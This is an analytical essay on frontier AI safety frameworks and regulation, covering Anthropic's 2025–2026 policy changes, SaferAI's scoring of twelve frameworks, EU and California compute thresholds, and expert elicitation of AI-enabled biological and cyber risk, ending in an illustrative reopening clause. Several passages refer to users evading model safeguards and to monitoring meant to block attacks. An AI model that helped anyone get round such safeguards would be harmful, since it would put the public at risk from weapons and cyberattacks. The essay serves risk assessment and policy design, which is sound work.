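Anthropic made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger from weapons came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. That may be correct, but the company loosened the standard just before it first had to meet it.

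At that point, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the company's central promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the original commitment as a duty to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

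Version 3.0 dropped that duty on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in certain circumstances, and only if the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
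- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in the most likely case, where a few competitors are close behind and some of them are careless. Anthropic has said it would still strongly consider a pause.

Anthropic argued that one company's pause might make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and a careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This is a serious argument, and it is better to change a commitment before a crisis than during one. Anthropic noted that the situation had not yet arisen. But two weeks earlier it had reported that it was finding it harder to show that its models were below one of its research thresholds, which means it gave up the promise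 when it was becoming more likely to have to keep it.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provided a more systematic comparison in December 2025. The researchers, from the research organisation SaferAI, scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave reasons and supporting quotations from the policies for each of the 780 scores.

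Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and such a company would have scored 75 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, usually because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

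The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They pointed out that, without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic and Google publish records of changes, although Google's is a short list that gives no reasons for most of them.

The absolute scores depend heavily on the criteria, which came from the same organisation, and the scoring involves judgement. The study measured what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. The 54 per cent figure is more persuasive because it includes only commitments that at least one developer already considered practical. Some companies' scores are now out of date. Two months after the study, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and Google published a more detailed policy in April 2026.

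### Why developers want room to change

The developers give two main reasons for flexibility. The first is that tests and safeguards go out of date. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that fixed lists of safeguards were too rigid. Google may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific safeguards, because it cannot always anticipate which ones will work. ExploitBench supports this reason, since a rule that tied OpenAI to the original test would have relied on questions the model might already have seen.

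However, a company can replace a test without weakening the standard. It could run the old and new tests on the same model and publish both results, so others can see whether the new test is easier to pass. The need for better tests also doesn't justify letting a company wait until it has seen a bad result to decide what follows from it.

Competition is the other reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. Google can take into account that similar models with weaker safeguards are already available. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by pointing to the risk that other companies' models already pose, but if that argument plays a major role, its board and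 the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report.

Keeping a dangerous model off the market may achieve little if a similar one is freely available, but Stelling and colleagues warned that companies that measure themselves against one another can all become less careful together. Suppose each company accepts a new model up to 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already on sale. After ten such releases, the risk could reach about 2.6 times the original (1.1^10), although no single step looked large. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not increase would prevent this if someone measured the risk from a fixed starting point. The NRC worried about a similar accumulation when it exempted its pipe rule from the usual cost test.

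### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest numerical threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Training a standard language model takes roughly six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each *token* (a word or part of a word) of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion, or 9 × 10^24, calculations, just under the threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, and can try to show that its model does not pose a systemic risk. As with precautionary classification, the model counts as risky unless there is good evidence otherwise.

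The Act requires the Commission to amend the number "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example if algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block an amendment. The Act sets no date for reconsidering the number, so the Commission must decide when a change is necessary, much as NRC staff had to after their ten-year re-estimate became an update "as necessary".

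A fixed threshold gradually becomes less conservative as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the computing power, about 1.1 × 10^24 calculations, and would escape the presumption. Cheaper hardware, by contrast, brings more developers over the threshold, including some whose models are far behind the best, which could be a reason to raise it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which partly makes up for an outdated threshold.

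Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. They must reassess the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that it is no longer adequate or that they have not followed it, and record what they changed and why. Google's timetable for reviewing its policy follows the code almost word for word. The code sets when signatories must review their thresholds, but they still define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable.

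California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions, including the one that contains the computing threshold, but the legislature has no duty to act on this advice. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for frameworks after amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

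The duty to justify changes could answer the complaint that companies weaken their commitments without explanation, but it applies to the framework a company publishes under the law, which may not be its best-known safety policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) created a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements. This document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The *Preparedness Framework*, with its instruction to halt development at the Critical level, remains a company policy that in places goes further than the law requires. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in a separate document. A company that arranges its policies this way could presumably drop a voluntary promise to pause without owing the state a justification, if the promise was never in its legal framework.

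## Expert elicitation of AI risk

A reopening clause for an AI threshold needs a study that could show the threshold was too lenient. Company thresholds describe what a model can do, so the study has to estimate how much harm a model with that ability would cause. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts to set priorities among the dangers, which does not settle how much harm a particular ability would cause. Since 2025, a few research groups have asked panels to connect particular test results with probabilities of harm. One panel took eight weeks, compared with five years for the NRC's study. Such studies are clearly feasible, but it is less clear how far a regulator could rely on their numbers.

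### Biological risk and a test passed early

The largest study of how AI might help people make biological weapons is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

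FRI first asked experts for the probability that human action would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that probability would change if AI had reached each of thirteen levels of ability by early 2026. One level was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert gave a baseline risk of 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached that level. For an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, the extra 1.2 percentage points mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, and no company threshold comes with a comparable estimate.

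Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. FRI then worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to compare AI with real teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. AI had probably reached another of the thirteen levels too. An interim value of 0.3 per cent would therefore have been five times too low by the experts' own estimates.

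That reading takes the 1.5 per cent too literally. If AI matched top virologists by early 2026, it would probably be improving quickly in other ways, and experts may have raised their estimates partly for that reason. They also expected safeguards to reduce the risk a great deal. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, but at 0.4 per cent if developers also made their safeguards hard to evade and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen orders. The risk implied by a test result therefore depends on what protections are in place.

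### Cyberattacks and a chain of estimates

FRI's experts went from a test result to a risk in one jump. SaferAI, the organisation that scored the companies' safety policies, divides the journey into steps:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of getting through each stage, since an attacker has to get through all of them. For each factor, SaferAI describes the hardest task an AI system can solve on a standard hacking test and asks experts to estimate the factor given that capability. Repeating the question with harder tasks gives a curve that relates test scores to dollars of damage.

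In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) applied expert elicitation to one stage, the creation of malicious software by a criminal group. They told experts that the group had a 25 per cent chance of succeeding without AI. On average, the experts raised this to between 30 and 35 per cent with the models of the time, and to between 40 and 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Experts had fifteen minutes for each task, and only seven answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

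The full version, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), modelled nine kinds of attack but used a human panel for only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers approached 43 specialists, of whom nine took part. The model had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert estimated up to 50 values, with a range for each, both before and after a group discussion. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's account for general readers, one such exercise costs $10,000.

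To combine the answers, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a mixture distribution, which was one of the more cautious ways to combine answers that the NRC considered. Drawing every value from the same expert also preserves the effect of an expert who is pessimistic about every factor.

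For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had a language model play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare this simulated panel with the human one, its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was much higher, in places by more than a factor of ten. On present evidence, a regulator that wants a cautious value should not take it from a simulated panel. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a stricter way of evaluating such panels.

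The simulated experts also gave an odd result in two of the nine models, where attacks with current AI did less harm than attacks without AI. Their stated reason was that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but Murray and colleagues found that part of the effect came from the width of the estimated ranges. For example, a factor with a median of 10 and an error factor of ten has a mean of about 27. If an estimator raises the median to 15 for attackers with AI but reduces the error factor to three, the mean falls to about 19. The model then shows AI reducing the risk, even though the median has risen by half.

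Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that specialists could find out where they disagree.

### Two routes to the same estimate

Halstead and Righetti (2026) used both approaches in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They studied malicious programs that spread between computers unaided and destroy data. Two such programs caused an estimated $1 billion and $10 billion of damage in 2017. With FRI, they surveyed 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters in the summer of 2025. A second round that winter again had 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts.

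Their model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members could launch such an attack by the chance that at least one would want to. If the result for class *i* is p_i, the chance of at least one attack in a year is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Suppose only two classes matter, with chances of 10 and 20 per cent. The chance of an attack is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent. If AI raises the first class's chance to 50 per cent, the chance of an attack rises to 60 per cent. With damage of $10 billion per attack, the expected loss rises from $2.8 billion to $6 billion a year.

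Survey respondents imagined that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the most powerful class of attack software within three months, and that anyone could download the AI model without safeguards. Under this scenario, the risk model implied roughly $1 billion to $10 billion of extra damage a year from the first big attack alone. When respondents were asked directly, their median probability of an attack costing $10 billion or more roughly tripled, and their estimates of total damage rose two- to fivefold.

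The two methods gave estimates of the same order of magnitude, which is mildly reassuring, but they were not independent. The same people answered both sets of questions after reading the same briefing, which left out the researchers' own probabilities, and Halstead and Righetti supplied the risk model's damage figures themselves.

The median expert on the panel expected AI to reach the imagined level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti write that both forecasts "now appear conservative", because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model brought a dramatic improvement in 2026. By "conservative" they mean probably too late, which a regulator would consider incautious. They do not think AI has reached the level yet, since no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would reach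 it.

### Where the chain is weakest

Small disagreements about each factor compound when the factors are multiplied. If AI increases each of SaferAI's four main factors by half, the total risk rises about fivefold (1.5⁴). If it doubles each of them, the risk rises sixteenfold. An expert who underestimates all ten factors in the ransomware model by 20 per cent will estimate about a tenth of the true risk (0.8¹⁰).

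Some factors are much harder to estimate than others. In the ransomware study, experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do, than about the probability that an attacker gets through a given stage. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Probabilities produced less disagreement partly because they cannot exceed 100 per cent, which limits how far apart two estimates can be. The quantities also depend on criminals' decisions, which a test of a model's hacking ability does not measure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a test score with any of the factors. Their two tests also leave out some of the necessary skills, such as deceiving people.

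The ransomware model also treats the factors as independent and assumes that defences stay the same. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* thought these omissions could matter more than anything the experts had estimated. If attacks became very profitable, their number could soar, and if losses mounted, companies would spend more on security. The commenter suggested simply asking experts how much damage they expect, since they would take such reactions into account. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It agreed that assuming fixed defences was probably the biggest drawback for now.

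The commenter has the stronger argument about estimating the total, because careful estimates of the included factors cannot make up for omitting one that changes the answer tenfold. SaferAI's method is more useful for finding out why experts disagree and which factor to measure next. Asking experts about both the total and the factors takes little more work than asking about one, and if the answers differ greatly, a regulator would have reason not to rely on either.

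### Measuring one factor directly

Researchers can test some links in the chain by experiment. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 forecasters had expected. The table gives the share of novices who completed all three main tasks.

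| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to five people who succeeded without AI and four who succeeded with it, so the trial could have detected a large benefit but not a small one. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that AI would leave the success rate at 7 per cent or raise it to 20 per cent. Four successes among 77 people are about 900 times as probable under the first assumption as under the second, so the chance of the large benefit drops from one half to about 1 in 900. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this kind of updating, which starts with experts' judgement and revises it as new test results come in.

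The forecasters revised their estimates of the danger much less. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The small change is reasonable because the trial showed what novices could do with the models of 2025, and an outbreak in 2028 might involve better models or more skilled people.

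The starting figure of 0.3 per cent is more puzzling. FRI's earlier panel had put the risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent once AI matched top virologists. AI had done so by the time Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, yet their forecasters also gave 0.3 per cent. These forecasters were different people answering a slightly broader question, and some may have been counting on safeguards. Experts may also exaggerate how much a hypothetical result would change their minds. A regulator could check this by asking the same panel before and after a model passes the test.

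Cyber researchers have started to run similar trials. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (May 2026) describes a study for the UK's AI Security Institute on how much AI helps people below expert level. Each such trial replaces one of the experts' guesses with a measurement, but nobody can run a trial to measure how many criminals would decide to attack.

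### What carries over from pipes

SaferAI cites the NRC's use of expert elicitation as a precedent. The procedure can be applied to AI, and in both fields the worst events have never happened.

The pipe experts, however, had decades of cracks and leaks to draw on, and enough small coolant losses to check part of their work. Evidence about cyberattacks is patchier. Attackers reveal little, mostly their successes, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues warn that figures more than a year old may be out of date. Evidence about biological attacks is even scarcer.

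Pipes also change slowly, so NRC contractors could still make a like-for-like comparison when they re-examined the panel's estimates after twenty years. FRI's study was out of date within months. An estimate tied to a test score can last longer than one tied to a date, because a regulator can look up the risk for whatever score a new model achieves. But this stops working once models solve every task on the test, because their scores no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a far more dangerous one.

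The biggest difference between estimating pipe breaks and estimating attacks is that attackers adapt to whatever defenders have neglected. One ransomware group known for both locking and stealing victims' files increasingly only steals them, which changes the stages of an attack and the damage it does. A pipe's break frequency can be treated as a property of the pipe and its operating conditions, because corrosion does not speed up when a plant changes its inspections. The frequency of attacks depends partly on the safeguards that the estimate leads a regulator to require, so a panel has to know which safeguards to assume.

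Experiments like Active Site's are quick, so an expert panel on AI risk can learn from its mistakes much sooner than a panel on pipes can, provided that someone pays for the experiments.

### How well AI experts forecast

Most of the evidence about AI experts' forecasts concerns test scores, which are easy to check. A 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants included questions about such scores, and 38 of its questions on AI and other subjects had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject specialists were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI models scored significantly higher than both groups had predicted on three well-known tests, and that superforecasters underestimated progress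 most.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment that began in 2021. Progress on a mathematics test was so fast that the actual score fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast about right on two tests and fairly close on two more. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, one of the two hacking tests in SaferAI's models. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* judged that forecasters had been about right on tests but had underestimated the industry's revenue. But in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts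 and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* said recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

Experts have therefore tended to underestimate how fast AI improves, while in the laboratory trial they overestimated how useful it would be. These errors may partly cancel in an estimate of total risk, but a regulator cannot count on that, especially since the evidence for the second error comes from a single trial.

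The record also bears on whether to give better forecasters more weight. Many questions about AI can be settled quickly, whereas the pipe panel had no such questions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was a task that takes a skilled person 3.4 hours. Scores on such questions could be used to weight forecasts, but only for that part of the chain. Machine-learning researchers were better than superforecasters at predicting the mathematics test, while superforecasters were better than virologists at predicting the laboratory trial. A forecaster who predicts test scores well may therefore deserve little weight on questions about harm.

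### How much margin to add

A regulator can avoid the best-documented error, misjudging when a capability will arrive, by asking the panel to estimate the risk at each test score rather than predict a date. Testers then measure the score, so it does not matter when the experts expected a system to reach it. The margin has to cover only errors in the estimated risk at each score.

That step still needs a wide margin, partly because experts disagree so much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports on FRI's regular survey of AI experts, found that about half the variation in forecasts came from individuals' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. If a regulator sets an interim value at a typical expert's 95th percentile, that expert's forecast implies a 5 per cent chance that the value is too low. Including the disagreement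 makes the spread about 1.41 times as wide and raises that chance to about 12 per cent.

Even that assumes experts know how uncertain they are. In the ransomware study, people whose estimates were far from the group's average should have given wider ranges, since they had reason to doubt themselves. Some did, but for at least one expert, the width of the ranges had almost no connection to how far the estimates were from the average.

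Halstead and Righetti describe their figures as guides to the order of magnitude, and a margin has to reflect that. Suppose two panels estimate the same unchanged risk, with independent errors and an error factor of ten. There is a 29 per cent chance that the second estimate will be more than three times the first. A threefold margin, which might be ample for a well-studied pipe, would therefore often trigger a needless reassessment. Cutting that chance to 5 per cent would take a margin of about 26-fold, but a clause that allowed a tenfold rise in the risk of an epidemic without reassessment would offer little protection.

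Better measurement would help more than a wider margin. If the same experts answer the same questions in both rounds, many of their individual biases cancel out, and a change in the median is more likely to reflect new evidence. But a returning panel will also repeat any mistake its members share, so its estimates need to be checked against outside results, such as laboratory trials and records of real attacks.

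## Designing a reopening clause for an AI evaluation threshold

Many proposals for conditional AI rules follow the form that Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes, in which the developer of a model with a certain dangerous capability must have certain safeguards ready or delay the model. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued in 2024 that people who want regulation to wait for evidence should name the evidence that would justify acting. A reopening clause adds a second condition, under which a bad enough study result lowers the threshold.

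The closest published model for a reopening clause is in O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. Their hypothetical law covers models that make an untrained person 50 per cent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or that halve the cost of doing so. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify such models with error rates of at most 1 per cent and at a price of at most $10,000 a test. The wording specifies who decides, what numerical criteria apply and how soon the decision takes effect, which most company policies leave open. But it governs when a law starts rather than when a threshold is reassessed, and it delays the law until compliance is cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the danger could arise before the tool is available.

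### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration. The test, the authority and every number in it are invented.

1. The test gives a model 200 different simulated company networks to attack without human help. The model's score is the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its success rate.
2. Developers must apply enhanced safeguards to any model that scores 30 per cent or more. These are identity checks for users of its hacking abilities, monitoring that blocks attacks, and stronger protection against theft of the model. The Authority sets this interim threshold on the assumption that a model scoring 30 per cent, with only ordinary safeguards, would add at most $200 million a year to the expected damage from cyberattacks.
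3. The Authority appoints twelve experts to estimate that damage for scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. It gives their probability distributions equal weight and uses the mean of the combined distribution. Eight complete sets of answers are enough.
4. The panel reports within twelve weeks, and the Authority publishes the estimates.
5. If the estimate for a score of 30 per cent is above $400 million, the Authority must act within two weeks. It lowers the threshold to the highest of the five scores with an estimate of $200 million or less. If there is none, every model needs enhanced safeguards.
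6. Developers then have four weeks to apply enhanced safeguards to models already in use. The Authority does not have to show that the benefits exceed the costs.
7. If the estimate is below $100 million, the Authority must consider raising the threshold and publish its reasons within six months.
8. If the panel misses its deadline, the threshold falls to 20 per cent until it reports.
9. Until the panel reports, developers may not release the weights of a model that scores 10 per cent or more. Afterwards, they may do so only up to the highest score with an estimate of $50 million or less.
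10. The Authority appoints a new panel every year. It also does so within two weeks if a model scores 50 per cent or more, if the best score rises by 15 percentage points since the last panel, or if a model appears to have contributed to an attack causing $50 million of damage.

The confidence limit in paragraph 1 expresses "cannot rule out" as a number. A model that takes over 44 of the 200 networks has a success rate of 22 per cent, but its score is about 27 per cent, because a true rate that high would still be consistent with the result. The networks have to differ because repeated attempts at one task reveal little. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports that an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take a person about two hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results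 on the rest.

The panel's question must be written as carefully as the test. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) lists five things that a usable forecast must specify: the release being considered and its safeguards, the harm and how severe it has to be, the deadline, the places covered, and how far the model must have caused the harm. If the question omits the last, one expert may count every attack in which criminals used the model, while another counts only those that would have failed without it.

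### Three possible results

The table gives two invented sets of estimates for the expected extra damage, in millions of dollars a year.

| Score | If the panel finds more risk | If the panel finds less risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 |
| 20% | 170 | 25 |
| 30% | 600 | 60 |
| 40% | 1,500 | 150 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 400 |

In the first case, the estimate for a score of 30 per cent is three times the interim assumption and above the $400 million trigger, so the threshold drops to 20 per cent. Suppose that, two weeks after the clause took effect, a developer had released the model that scored 27 per cent. Ordinary safeguards were enough then, but the developer now has to add the enhanced ones by week 18. Interpolating between the panel's figures on a logarithmic scale puts that model's extra damage at about $410 million a year. Letting firms release models before the study is finished would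 therefore allow roughly $125 million in extra damage over the sixteen weeks. If the study had taken as long as the NRC's, the same model would have added about $2 billion.

The outcome here depends on the aggregation rule, as it could have with pipes. If nine of the experts put the damage at $200 million and three put it at $1.8 billion, the arithmetic mean is $600 million, which lowers the threshold, but the geometric mean is about $346 million, which leaves it unchanged. Developers will complain, correctly, that a quarter of the panel can tighten the threshold, and they should do so before the panel meets.

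If the panel finds less risk, the estimate for a score of 30 per cent is $60 million, so the Authority must consider raising the threshold to 40 per cent, but it doesn't have to raise it. The panel may have considered only criminals, for example, and left out hostile states. The delay of up to six months would matter less to the leading developers than to those with smaller models, because the leaders' next models may well score above 40 per cent anyway.

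An estimate between $200 million and $400 million would mean that the interim assumption was too low, but not by enough to reopen the rule. With this margin, developers would not face a new threshold because of a difference that a second panel might not find. The public would bear some extra risk as a result, and the published figures would show how much.

In the third case, week twelve passes without a report, and the threshold falls to 20 per cent. A developer that withholds data from the panel therefore faces a stricter rule. If the government underfunds the Authority, developers have a reason to lobby for a larger budget. Experts who want a strict rule might also stall to trigger the default, but five of the twelve would have to do so, since eight sets of answers are enough.

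### How fast the panel has to work

The NRC's panel had preliminary estimates 14 months after its first meeting and a final report after 62 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, down from every seven months. The table applies both rates. The last row covers the illustrative clause from the day it takes effect to the day developers must have the new safeguards working.

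| | Time | Doublings at four months | Growth in task length | Doublings at seven months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC preliminary estimates | 14 months | 3.5 | 11-fold | 2 | 4-fold |
| NRC final report | 62 months | 15.5 | 46,000-fold | 8.9 | 460-fold |
| Six-week elicitation | 1.4 months | 0.35 | 1.3-fold | 0.2 | 1.15-fold |
| Whole clause | 18 weeks | 1.0 | 2-fold | 0.6 | 1.5-fold |

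The second row shows only that a panel working at the NRC's pace would be advising on models that nobody uses any more. It is not a forecast. Anthropic credits Claude Opus 4.6 with tasks that take a person 12 hours, and 15.5 doublings from there would give tasks that take nearly 280 working years. The six weeks of questions and discussion are only part of the delay. The illustrative clause allows another six weeks for recruiting experts and checking their answers, and six more for the Authority and the developers to act.

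Suppose the best model scores 15 per cent at the start, and each doubling multiplies its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.8. It would score about 18 per cent after a six-week elicitation, 24 per cent after 18 weeks and 58 per cent after 14 months, by which time it would have passed the highest score the panel had considered.

The doubling time describes a narrow kind of progress. METR's *time horizon*, the usual measure of task length, is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model has a predicted 50% chance of completing, not how long the model can work alone. The tasks are self-contained, have results that a computer can check, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. The time horizon also does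 not estimate harm, so the danger does not necessarily double when the horizon does.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The overall trend seems more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, although the horizons of individual models could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

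Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend badly overstates progress on real work. In data from inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR's own tests support this for some kinds of work. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

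These are good reasons to use the time horizon as a trigger only for the kind of task it measures. They do not justify a timetable as long as the NRC's. Even if the time horizon doubled every 14 months, half as fast as the older seven-month trend, it would double more than four times during a 62-month study.

### Events as well as dates

A yearly review can come eleven months after the model that made it necessary. Paragraph 10 therefore lets events start a new panel early and keeps the yearly date as a backstop. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) says that aviation regulators already combine event triggers with fixed dates. It proposes that every AI governance document should state which events end its validity, when it expires regardless of events, and who must start the review, and it claims that no current AI instrument does all three. That seems right about the thresholds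 themselves, although the EU's code of practice comes fairly close to doing so for the frameworks that contain them.

The release of a new model is the easiest event to define, but releases are too frequent to call a new expert panel for each one. It is better to test every important model and call the panel only after a large jump in the results. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so testing need not delay the decision for long. But the jump has to be large compared with the error in the test. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the rule had been to call a panel at 8 hours, whether the panel met would have depended on which part of that range the regulator used.

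A reopening clause needs a separate trigger for a *saturated* test, one that the best models have nearly mastered, because their scores can no longer rise enough to set off the other triggers. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The clause requires a new panel when the score reaches 50 per cent, well before the test is saturated, because the experts gave no estimates beyond that score.

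Incidents provide the clearest evidence, but it arrives later than any other kind. The clause requires only that a model "appears" to have contributed to an incident, because a regulator that had to prove causation first could spend years on it, as the governments did in Alaska. Waiting for an incident is not acceptable when the harm could be on the scale of an epidemic.

Abaluck proposes using forecasts instead of incidents as the trigger. AI systems with access to the developers' code and research notes would continually estimate the chances of specific disasters, and a rule fixed in advance would combine these estimates into one number, perhaps by taking the highest. If that number rose high enough, development would pause until it fell again. Such a system could keep up with rapid AI development because it could update its estimates every day. But Abaluck acknowledges that the best AI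 forecasters are still worse than proven human ones, and he would test them against people first. For now, their forecasts would be a better reason to convene a panel than to pause a company's development.

Another proposal, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), would move the threshold with the pace of AI progress. It borrows from banking rules that make banks hold more capital in a boom. Requirements would tighten when an index of AI capabilities rose quickly and relax when progress slowed. It argues that developers can time their releases around a fixed threshold, for example by releasing a model just before it reaches 30 per cent. A moving threshold is harder to game but also harder to plan for. The illustrative clause keeps the threshold fixed between panels and brings the next panel forward if capabilities surge.

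### A study that reported without a trigger

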